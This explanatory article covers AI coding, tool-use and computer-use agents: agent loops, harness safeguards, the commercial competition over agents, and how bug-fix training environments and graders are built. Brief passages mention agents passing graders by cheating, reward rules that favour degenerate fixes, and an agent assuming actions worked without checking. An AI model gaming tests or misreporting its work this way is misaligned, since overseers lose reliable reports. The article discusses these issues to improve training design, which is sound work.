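# Agentic coding, tool use and computer use as targets of competition between AI developers

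## What AI agents are and how they act on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing the next action until the task ends. A chatbot only replies to a question, but an agent can first open files, run programs, search the web or click through a website, and its main product is often a changed file or a completed form. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now train their models for three kinds of agent work. In agentic coding, the model writes and runs code over many steps. In tool use, it calls other software through defined functions. In computer use, it operates software through the screen, with screenshots as input and mouse and keyboard actions as output.

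### The agent loop

A language model takes in text (and, in most current models, images) and produces text, but it cannot run anything. The program around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results and manages what the model's input contains.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's instruction, standing instructions from the developer, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are word fragments encoded as numbers, and produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. After a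 tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the output and any reasoning the model wrote before the call to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a short job. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the name of a code file. The model's first output is a call to run the project's tests, and the harness runs them and returns the results, which show three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. With both in the prompt, it produces an edit to auth.ts and a call to run the tests again. All three pass. The model's fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the harness stops. If a test had still failed, the harness would have added the new error message to the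 prompt and continued the loop. This feedback is the main difference between an agent and a model that writes a plausible fix in one go.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, put the same loop in two lines:

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

Here q is the instruction, and hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. In the first line, the model π produces the next action aₜ from q and hₜ. In the second line, the software S carries out the action, which moves it from state sₜ to a new state and yields a new observation oₜ₊₁. The first line does not include the state because the agent sees the software only through observations, such as a command's output or a screenshot. A setting inside a closed menu or a file the agent never opened cannot affect its choice.

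The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the whole conversation each time, and the total text sent over a job grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that reusing earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt makes the computation needed to run the model grow roughly linearly instead. The conversation must also fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When it nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can be lost at that point.

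The harness also provides safeguards. Claude Code can ask the user before it edits a file or runs a command, or have a second model review these actions and block risky ones. It saves a copy of each file before changing it, but these copies cannot reverse an action on a remote database. Users can cap the number of turns and the money spent.

Researchers can partly measure how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the harness. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models under different harnesses on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 programming problems from real projects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 43.6% with SWE-Agent, a widely used research harness, and 52.7% with one that Wong and colleagues built at Meta and Harvard. The second result was about the same as the 52.0% that Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model, scored in Anthropic's harness.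 A score on an agent test therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a developer can improve its agents by working on either.

### Three ways of acting

Whatever an agent does, the model's part is to write out a request. What differs is the thing at the other end.

The oldest way for an agent to act on a computer is through the shell, the text window in which programmers start programs and handle files. Codex gives its model a shell tool whose main argument is the command to run. This one tool can do a wide range of work, because a command can search a thousand files or run a program that the model has just written. It suits coding, data analysis and any other work on files.

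Structured tool calls are narrower. A company exposes particular functions of its software, such as "search this mailbox" or "create an invoice", and the model fills in the arguments. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) recounts how the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic open-sourced in November 2024, has become the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic handed the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

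The third route needs no cooperation from whoever made the software. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes how the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action and a position, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The harness moves the real mouse and returns a new screenshot. The model has 17 such actions, including typing, dragging, scrolling and zooming in on small text. It can send several at once (click the search box, type, take a screenshot), and the harness should run them in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click lands in the wrong place. Each screenshot takes up about 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. Anthropic lists wrong coordinates, scrolling and spreadsheet cells among the weak points, and says Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

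These differences lead to a rough order of preference. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude uses a ready-made connector to a service if one exists, which Anthropic calls "the fastest and most reliable path". Otherwise, it works in a web browser, and it uses the rest of the screen only as a last resort.

The evidence that agents work faster through commands and scripts than through the screen is stronger than the evidence that they work more reliably. *OpenComputer* (2026) presents a collection of desktop tasks in which programs check the final result. On 343 tasks suited to both methods, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task with commands and scripts and 622 seconds through the screen. But the model completed 67.2% of the tasks with commands and scripts and 73.0% through the screen.

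*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines where agents' errors come from, using 440 tasks in 18 applications. The command-line agents could not program freely and could change things only through a fixed library of operations for each application, so the results apply more to structured tool calls than to the shell. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%, although the latter ran on a newer model. The researchers then read 80 failed attempts of each kind. In 93.8% of the command-line failures, the library lacked an operation or described it wrongly. Of the screen failures, 61.3% were errors in a sequence of steps, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and in the rest the agent never found the right menu or control. Filling the gaps in the library raised the command-line score to 69.3%, but the researchers used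 the graders' own requirements to decide what to add, so the figure is an upper limit rather than what a user could expect at the start. Still, the improvement shows that agents with structured tools are limited by which operations people have provided. An application's visible interface already provides nearly all of them.

Some tasks are poorly suited to control through the screen, however good the interface is. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks, chosen to favour commands, that involved filtering long lists, changing items in bulk or carrying information between apps. The command-line agents needed 10.7 steps on average, about half as many as the screen agents, and no screen agent scored above 11% on the tasks that spanned several apps. The paper attributes the gap to a structural limit of working from one screenshot at a time. The test doesn't establish this,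 because the screen agents ran on fairly small models while at least one of the command-line agents used GPT-5.3 Codex.

The gap looks smaller when the same model is tested both ways. Aggarwal and Welleck gave recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash four tasks, such as finding a way through a simulated building. The models did each task through a screen and through direct text calls to the same operations. The two scores were within four points of each other on every task, and the models scored higher with the screen on two.

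Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, note that standard set-ups take two to three seconds to return a new screenshot after each action. They built a version that returns one in under 30 milliseconds and found that it could make agents slower overall, because the models had learned to act at the old pace. In one run, the screenshot arrived before the "Save As" window had opened, and the agent did not request another for 5.8 seconds.

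### Training terms

A model acquires these abilities in stages. In pre-training, a developer trains it to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and code. This teaches the model programming languages and how software behaves, but most of that text records finished work, with little of the trial and error that led to it.

Later stages of training supply the trial and error. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the model's reasoning, its actions, and the information it received after each action. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects good trajectories from people or other models and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well.

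Reinforcement learning therefore needs a place for the agent to act and a way to score its attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them for the research group Epoch AI, describe the environment as the simulated or real software in which the agent acts. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores the attempt. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a software project, frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The agent must fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, the agent must build a table of revenue by region in a clone of Excel, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. Coding environments often hold a single task each, while one Excel clone may support hundreds.

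A developer can use an environment for reinforcement learning, reserve it for testing, or run a capable model in it and save the successful trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. Practitioners draw the line between "environment" and "task" in different places.

### From code completion to current agents

Wong and colleagues describe a progression from models that wrote short programs and completed a programmer's code, around 2021, to models that resolve real problems in public software projects. Agents grew out of experiments such as ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternated between written reasoning and actions like a search query. SWE-bench, a test introduced in 2023, presents a model with a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's own tests on its fix. Anthropic released computer use in October 2024. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out at the time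 that the model's new ability was returning the coordinates of a point in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this, so they had no reliable way to specify where to click. OpenAI followed with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, in January 2025. Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February, and OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April.

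Screen agents have since passed the human reference score of 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday desktop tasks and the test most often used for them. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues list results between 78.7% and 86.1% for four models released in 2026. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a sample of 50 OSWorld tasks, giving credit for partly finished work. At its low reasoning setting, the model averaged 90.8% and took about 90 seconds per task. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, with the model set to reason at greater length, it averaged 75.0%, and a typical task took 15 minutes and cost $7.39.

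Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026, using a model to classify the transcripts. Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Over those months, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about a tenth to a fifth. The analysis covers only sessions with a person at the keyboard, and Anthropic describes the excluded sessions as a substantial share of activity.

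## Why AI developers compete for these abilities

The most obvious reason developers compete over agents is that businesses now spend more on AI for coding than on AI chatbots. Developers can also train agents at a very large scale, because a computer can grade much of the work, and they use their own coding agents to build the next model. They expect agents to spread from programming to the rest of office work, most of which is done with software.

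### What businesses pay for

Developers charge most business customers by the token, and agents use many tokens. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the investment-research firm Sacra, lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a chat reply with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.4 cents. A coding agent that took 50 steps, with prompts averaging 60,000 tokens because the harness sends the whole conversation each time, would read 3 million tokens and, at 500 per step, write 25,000. The job would cost $12.50 before any discount for repeated input, about 900 times as much as the chat reply.

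Spending can therefore rise steeply without new users, sometimes by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

The best public record of this spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025. A week after filing, Anthropic added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for that quarter alone.

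It is harder to establish how much of this comes from coding, because Anthropic splits its revenue by how customers pay (79% from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026) and not by type of work. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a reading of the S-1 by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that users on Anthropic's enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much. This compares an average with a group of heavy users, so it exaggerates the gap between a typical programmer and a typical office worker, but it does show that the largest bills come from heavy users of Claude Code.

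When Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion fundraising in February, it said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of January. That implies at most about $1.25 billion at the start of the year, or about a seventh of the $9 billion run-rate that Sacra estimates for the whole company at that time. The Claude Code figure is now old, and it leaves out other companies' coding tools that run on Claude.

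Those tools may have mattered more than Claude Code did. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, notes that two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports a guess among investors that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both are coding assistants that let users choose a competitor's model instead of Claude. If the guess is right, Anthropic had a strong motive to sell its own coding agent. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five together supplied about 25% of revenue, and none supplied more than 10%.

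The most detailed estimate of the whole market comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that discloses in its report that it invests in Anthropic. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 people who decide on AI spending at US companies and combined their answers with its own market analysis. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that companies spent $34.0 billion on AI for coding in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the year before, and $25.0 billion on chatbots, three times as much. Claude Code and Codex took $24.0 billion of the coding money, up from about $1 billion. Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition took the other $10.1 billion, but some of that reaches Anthropic and OpenAI because such companies buy models from the large developers. Menlo gains if investors believe in a large market that Anthropic leads, so the exact shares deserve some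 caution. The order of magnitude fits Anthropic's S-1, which reports $33.2 billion of revenue from all products in nine months.

Claude Code came out two months before the command-line version of Codex, and OpenAI has been trying to catch up since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes Codex as central to OpenAI's pitch to businesses, which now supply most of its revenue. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on 4 November that its enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground in those months, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) he blames a series of Claude Opus models that users disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

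High revenue has not made Anthropic reliably profitable. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. By then it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, to be spent over roughly two decades. Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the computing contracts include minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, while many customers pay by usage and have not committed to any spending in future years. Anthropic therefore needs work that uses a lot of computing and that customers will keep paying for, and agents are its best candidate.

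### Work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning depends on a score for every attempt. A computer can score code by running tests, and it gets the same result each time. A model's essay has no such test, so a person has to spend minutes reading it, and a second reader may disagree with the first.

Automated tests can score a model's work far more cheaply than people can. Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds, and in each round the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, for a total of 16 million attempts. If the tests for each attempt occupy one processor for ten seconds, scoring them all takes about 44,000 processor-hours, which a cloud company would rent out for a few thousand dollars. Tests that ran for two minutes would still cost only tens of thousands. If people scored 16 million essays instead, at ten minutes each, they would need about 2.7 million hours,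 a year's work for more than 1,300 people.

A developer can avoid that expense by having another language model grade the essays. This is fast and fairly cheap, but the grader has biases and misses some faults, and a model trained against it for millions of attempts has many chances to find these weaknesses. Tests are also imperfect, since they cover only what somebody thought to check. A program can pass them all and still be slow, insecure or hard for the next programmer to change. Code is still much easier to grade well than essays, and some of what a model learns from code may carry over to mathematics.

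Tool use and computer use share part of this advantage. A program can check a finished spreadsheet or a calendar entry against the intended result. Like the quality of an essay, the tone of an email to an annoyed customer is harder to check automatically. Developers can therefore train agents most easily on office tasks with a definite end state.

Being easy to check probably also helps coding agents sell. A company that buys one already has tests for its own software, so its programmers can reject much of the bad work without reading every line. A lawyer has no such tests for a contract drafted by an agent and must read it. This may be one reason programmers became heavy users before other professions. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

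### Building the next model

AI developers are large software companies, and they were among the first users of their own coding agents. An agent that speeds up experiments or writes training code helps its developer reach the next model sooner, which is worth more to the developer than the price of a subscription to the agent. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to speed up its own AI development, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned investors that AI might soon accelerate its progress enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. Eight days later, the company said it had met that threshold.

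### Beyond programming

Office workers far outnumber programmers, and most of them spend the day using email, spreadsheets, browsers and their company's databases. An agent that can write code, call tools and operate a screen can use nearly all of that software. Franzen describes Anthropic's stated aim as millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last weeks.

Early adoption gives this some support. Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026, and told investors that people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began merging Cowork with its chat app in September, so that a user can go from a question to a long task in one conversation. Anthropic also has room to grow. According to Fried,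 half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these payments made up less than 0.1% of those companies' expenses in the third quarter. Yet the users who cost under $75 a month are largely the office workers this plan depends on, and Menlo found that spending on coding was growing more than twice as fast as spending on chatbots.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether agents can do 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November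 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A simple calculation shows what the rise is worth to a client. Suppose the client tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only if the result is not good enough. Let p be the agent's success rate, H the freelancer's fee, a the cost of running the agent and c the cost of checking its work. The client expects to pay a + c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H whenever

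a + c < pH.

At the 2025 success rate, an agent was worth trying on a $500 project only if running it and checking its work cost a total of less than $12.50, and few people could check a set of architectural drawings for that. At a 41.3% success rate, the limit is about $206. So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can already be worth trying if the client can tell good work from bad.

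The index is also evidence against a strict version of the checkability argument. No program can decide whether an animation is as good as a professional's, but agents improved at such work very quickly. Either skills learned on checkable tasks transfer further than expected, or developers have found good enough ways to grade work that programs can't check. The index is a less direct guide to ordinary office jobs, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear end, while office workers spend much of their day finding out what colleagues want.

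In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. The question covered all uses of AI, and large organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool, so the result doesn't show that agents are useless to them. But it does mean that much current spending rests on expected benefits, and finance departments can cut such spending quickly.

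### How secure the lead is

Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In dollars, the increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Anthropic says that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but even without those reductions, growth would have been only about 52%.

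One possible explanation is that the programmers most eager for agents already have them. Another is that customers gave more of their new work to OpenAI, whose enterprise business was doubling in the same months. The published totals are consistent with both. Anthropic's research on Claude Code suggests that programmers were still adopting agents in the first half of the year. The share of projects showing signs of agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

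Observers disagree about how easily customers can switch developers. Rojas argues that switching is hard once a team has built its code reviews and internal tools around one model. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. It gives the example of Spellbook, which makes contract-review software and moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

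Menlo's figures fit Sacra's account better. Google's share of what companies spend on direct access to language models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. The market was growing fast, so some of that shift must reflect new customers choosing Anthropic rather than old ones leaving Google. Still, Google's established position did little to protect its share. Cheaper models add to the pressure. Matt Rogers, who runs the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to them was "existential".

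A good agent therefore earns a developer money for only a short time. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Much of this revenue comes from customers moving from one Claude model to the next, so the figure does not measure how many would switch to a competitor. But if a developer in Anthropic's position went more than six months without releasing a better model, it would have only older models to sell, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

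## Training data for coding agents

A developer that has to release a better coding model every few months needs a steady supply of new training tasks. Most of these tasks are built from fixes that programmers have already made to public software. Each fix provides a known answer, and the project's own tests can be used to grade the model's attempt.

### One task taken apart

Projects on GitHub keep every past version of their code. Each saved version is a commit, and the files together with their history form a repository. Users report bugs as issues. A programmer can propose a fix in a pull request, a set of changes that often includes new tests for the bug. To make a training task, a person or a program restores the repository to the commit just before the fix and uses the issue as the instruction.

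OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Two Django validators checked usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so both validators accepted "anna" followed by a line break. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

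The agent starts with the issue text and the unrepaired code. It works inside a container, a sealed package with the versions of Python and the libraries that the project needs, so that the code runs the same way on any machine. It has no access to the human fix or to the tests used to grade its work.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass once the bug is fixed. Here, they would check that each validator rejects a name ending in a line break. Pass-to-pass tests, such as a check that the validators accept "anna", pass on the old code and must keep passing. Before using the task, its maker runs both kinds of test on the old code and again with the human fix, to confirm that the results are as expected.

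Let F be the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, and let F✓ and P✓ be the tests in each set that pass after the agent's change. The usual reward is

r = 1 if F✓ = F and P✓ = P, and r = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Django task has two fail-to-pass tests, one for each validator, and 40 pass-to-pass tests. Four attempts might then score as follows.

| Attempt | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Reward |
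|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the pattern in both validators | 2 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 1 |
| Correct it in only one | 1 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 |
| Reject every username | 2 of 2 | 25 of 40 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0 of 2 | 40 of 40 | 0 |

The rule is harsh on the agent that corrected one validator, but rewarding the share of all tests passed would be worse, because an agent that changed nothing would score 40/42, or 95%. This problem is common because bug-fixing tasks typically have ten or even a hundred times as many pass-to-pass tests as fail-to-pass tests (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-MILE*).

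Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, give partial credit by scoring the two sets separately:

r = λ₁ · [all tests pass] + λ₂ · |F✓|/|F| + λ₃ · |P✓|/|P|

The bracket equals 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and the λs are weights. Correcting one validator now scores higher than changing nothing, but so does rejecting every username, unless λ₃ is at least 2.7 times λ₂.

### Making tasks in bulk

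The most direct way to get more tasks is to mine GitHub for more old fixes. SWE-Gym, an early collection, has about 2,400 tasks from 11 Python projects, and *MEnvAgent* (2026) attributes its small size to manual curation. Later collections automate this work. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 32,700 tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), 7,200 of them in Python and the rest in other programming languages. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhejiang University, has 807,693 tasks. The agent that builds them repeatedly checks its own work and looks for graders that a coding agent could pass by cheating.

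Few old fixes can be turned into training tasks. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the tests before and after 102,582 merged changes from 3,971 repositories. They kept a change only if at least one test began to pass and none got worse, which left 2,308 tasks, or about one in 44. Setting up the software for each old commit also takes a lot of work. Because a project's libraries change slowly, Liang and colleagues built one shared set-up per project for each quarter of a year, and finished the whole run in 30 hours.

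Planting bugs in working code avoids much of this, since one container can serve hundreds of tasks. In SWE-smith, programs and language models alter a project's code, undo earlier changes or combine several bugs. Existing tests that now fail become the fail-to-pass tests, and a model writes the issue text. SWE-smith has about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. Its storage works out at 6 megabytes per task, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for SWE-Gym, based on figures listed by Liang and colleagues.

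Planted bugs can be less instructive than natural ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model simply told to introduce bugs tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training on these bugs gave weaker results than training on bugs made by deleting large pieces of code.

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a system that uses no existing projects. A language model proposes a program that works entirely through text commands, so that tests can check all of its output. The model then divides the program into tasks about the size of a pull request. Agents create the empty files, write tests for each task and write the code. Because the tests are so strict about details, the coding agent is allowed to read them,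 but only after it has tried to write its own.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 704 trajectories from SWE-Playground solved 17.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The same base model solved 15.2% after training on about 2,000 SWE-smith trajectories. The difference was larger on a benchmark where the agent must write a test that reproduces a reported bug. The SWE-Playground model solved 4.5% of those problems, and none of the models trained on the other collections solved more than 1.5%. Invented projects therefore seem most useful for kinds of work that old bug fixes don't cover. But language models write both the tests and the code for these projects, so a misunderstanding common to both can go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues add that real repositories contain knowledge that a model could never work out from the rules of Python alone.

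All of these collections stay fixed while the model improves, and a task that the model always solves, or never solves, contributes almost nothing to reinforcement learning. Some researchers therefore let the model in training shape its own tasks. Wei and colleagues give one model two roles. As the injector, it damages a working project and weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the damage. As the solver, it receives the damaged project and the reverse of the test changes, with no issue text, and has to repair the code. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is

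- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic validity checks,
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The injector receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, and −0.575 for a bug that it repairs in seven of eight. Training this way raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The model stayed ahead of a copy trained in the same environments on human-curated issues and tests, even though both benchmarks use written bug reports and the model saw none in this training.

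Xiao and colleagues base a model's next training tasks on its past attempts. A larger model reads these attempts and summarises recurring mistakes and successful strategies, and the model in training then writes tasks around them. Each task must be well formed, refer to files that exist, run reliably and have at least one valid repair. After three rounds and 36,000 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 7.8 points. Wei and colleagues' method reached 47.0% with the same amount of compute.

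In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 tasks written by stronger models. The small model tries each task several times, and the system rewrites any task that proves too easy or too hard. In one case, the system kept the code, fix and tests and rewrote only the issue text. The model never solved a version that left the meaning of "interval" unclear. It always solved a version that named the faulty method, the failing input and the error message, even though that version was the shortest. The researchers kept a version that specified the correct behaviour exactly but gave no hint of where the bug was, which the model solved half the time.

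FrogNano's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 61.5% over five rounds of training on invented tasks, with about 300 tasks in each round. The first round raised the score to 49.1%, while training the same starting model on 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty raised it to 48.0%. Invented tasks were therefore about as good as real ones, and developers can make more of them as needed.

It is less clear how much careful difficulty matching helps. Kim and colleagues consider it important, but both sets in their comparison had passed the same difficulty filter. Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by rewarding the injector for any valid bug, regardless of difficulty, and the results barely changed. They suspect that a single solve rate is too noisy a signal for the injector to learn from. Rewriting each task until its solve rate is right, as Kim and colleagues do, may work better.

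### OpenSWE

OpenSWE, which Fu and colleagues released in March 2026, is the most fully documented of the large mined collections. It has 45,320 environments from about 12,800 Python repositories, and the project cost about $1.47 million. Fu and colleagues published the container recipes, the grading scripts and the system that made them. SWE-Universe is almost 18 times larger, but they count it among the industrial collections whose makers have not released their infrastructure.

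The process begins with pull requests. Fu and colleagues required the repository to have at least five stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, and to be mainly in Python. The pull request had to have a linked issue with a description and to change more than test files. They ran about 572,000 pull requests through the next stage, in which several agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 turn each one into an environment:

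1. An exploring agent reads the project's instructions and settings to find which libraries it needs and how to run its tests.
2. A second agent writes the recipe for the container.
3. A third writes the grading script. It picks out the tests that concern the issue and adds new ones where the originals leave gaps.
4. A program runs the script on the old code, where the tests must fail, and on the human fix, where they must pass.
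5. A fourth agent reads the results. It looks for false successes, such as a script that reports a pass without running any tests, and sends errors back to the agent that can correct them.

On 64 machines, this took about two weeks. About 8% of the pull requests became working environments.

An environment can run correctly and still contain a poor training task. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the issue requires checking a commit's full identifying code, but the tests accept its first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the exact text to change. To find tasks of useful difficulty, the researchers had GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, try every task four times, and kept the successful trajectories from tasks it solved once or twice. This left about 13,000 trajectories from roughly 9,000 environments, a fifth of the collection. The filter removes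 broken and trivial tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that were too hard for GLM-4.7, and those might have been the most useful for training a stronger model.

Fu and colleagues then trained two older Qwen models with supervised fine-tuning on these trajectories and, separately for comparison, on trajectories from SWE-rebench, an earlier mined collection. They had removed every task that also appears in SWE-bench Verified, their test set. The models solved the following shares of the test tasks with the SWE-Agent harness.

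| Source of trajectories | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

OpenSWE gave the smaller model a lead of 12.2 points and the larger one a lead of only 2.6. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality and diversity of their environments, but they also started from more than twice as many environments (45,300 against 18,800), so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of quality and quantity.

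They also found that scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training:

score ≈ a + b · log(training steps)

Under this rule, each doubling of training adds the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much training as the one before. The correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across two model sizes and two harnesses, and none of the four curves had levelled off. Fu and colleagues conclude that more environments would bring further gains, but the curves track training steps rather than distinct tasks. Five passes over 13,000 trajectories in batches of 128 come to about 508 steps, close to where the curves end, so part of the gain may come from repeating the same data.

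The training also improved results outside programming. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model rose from 58.0% to 66.2% and the larger from 60.4% to 72.6%. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the models gained 4.8 and 4.7 points. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose by less than 3 points. Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the planning and step-by-step reasoning that debugging involves.

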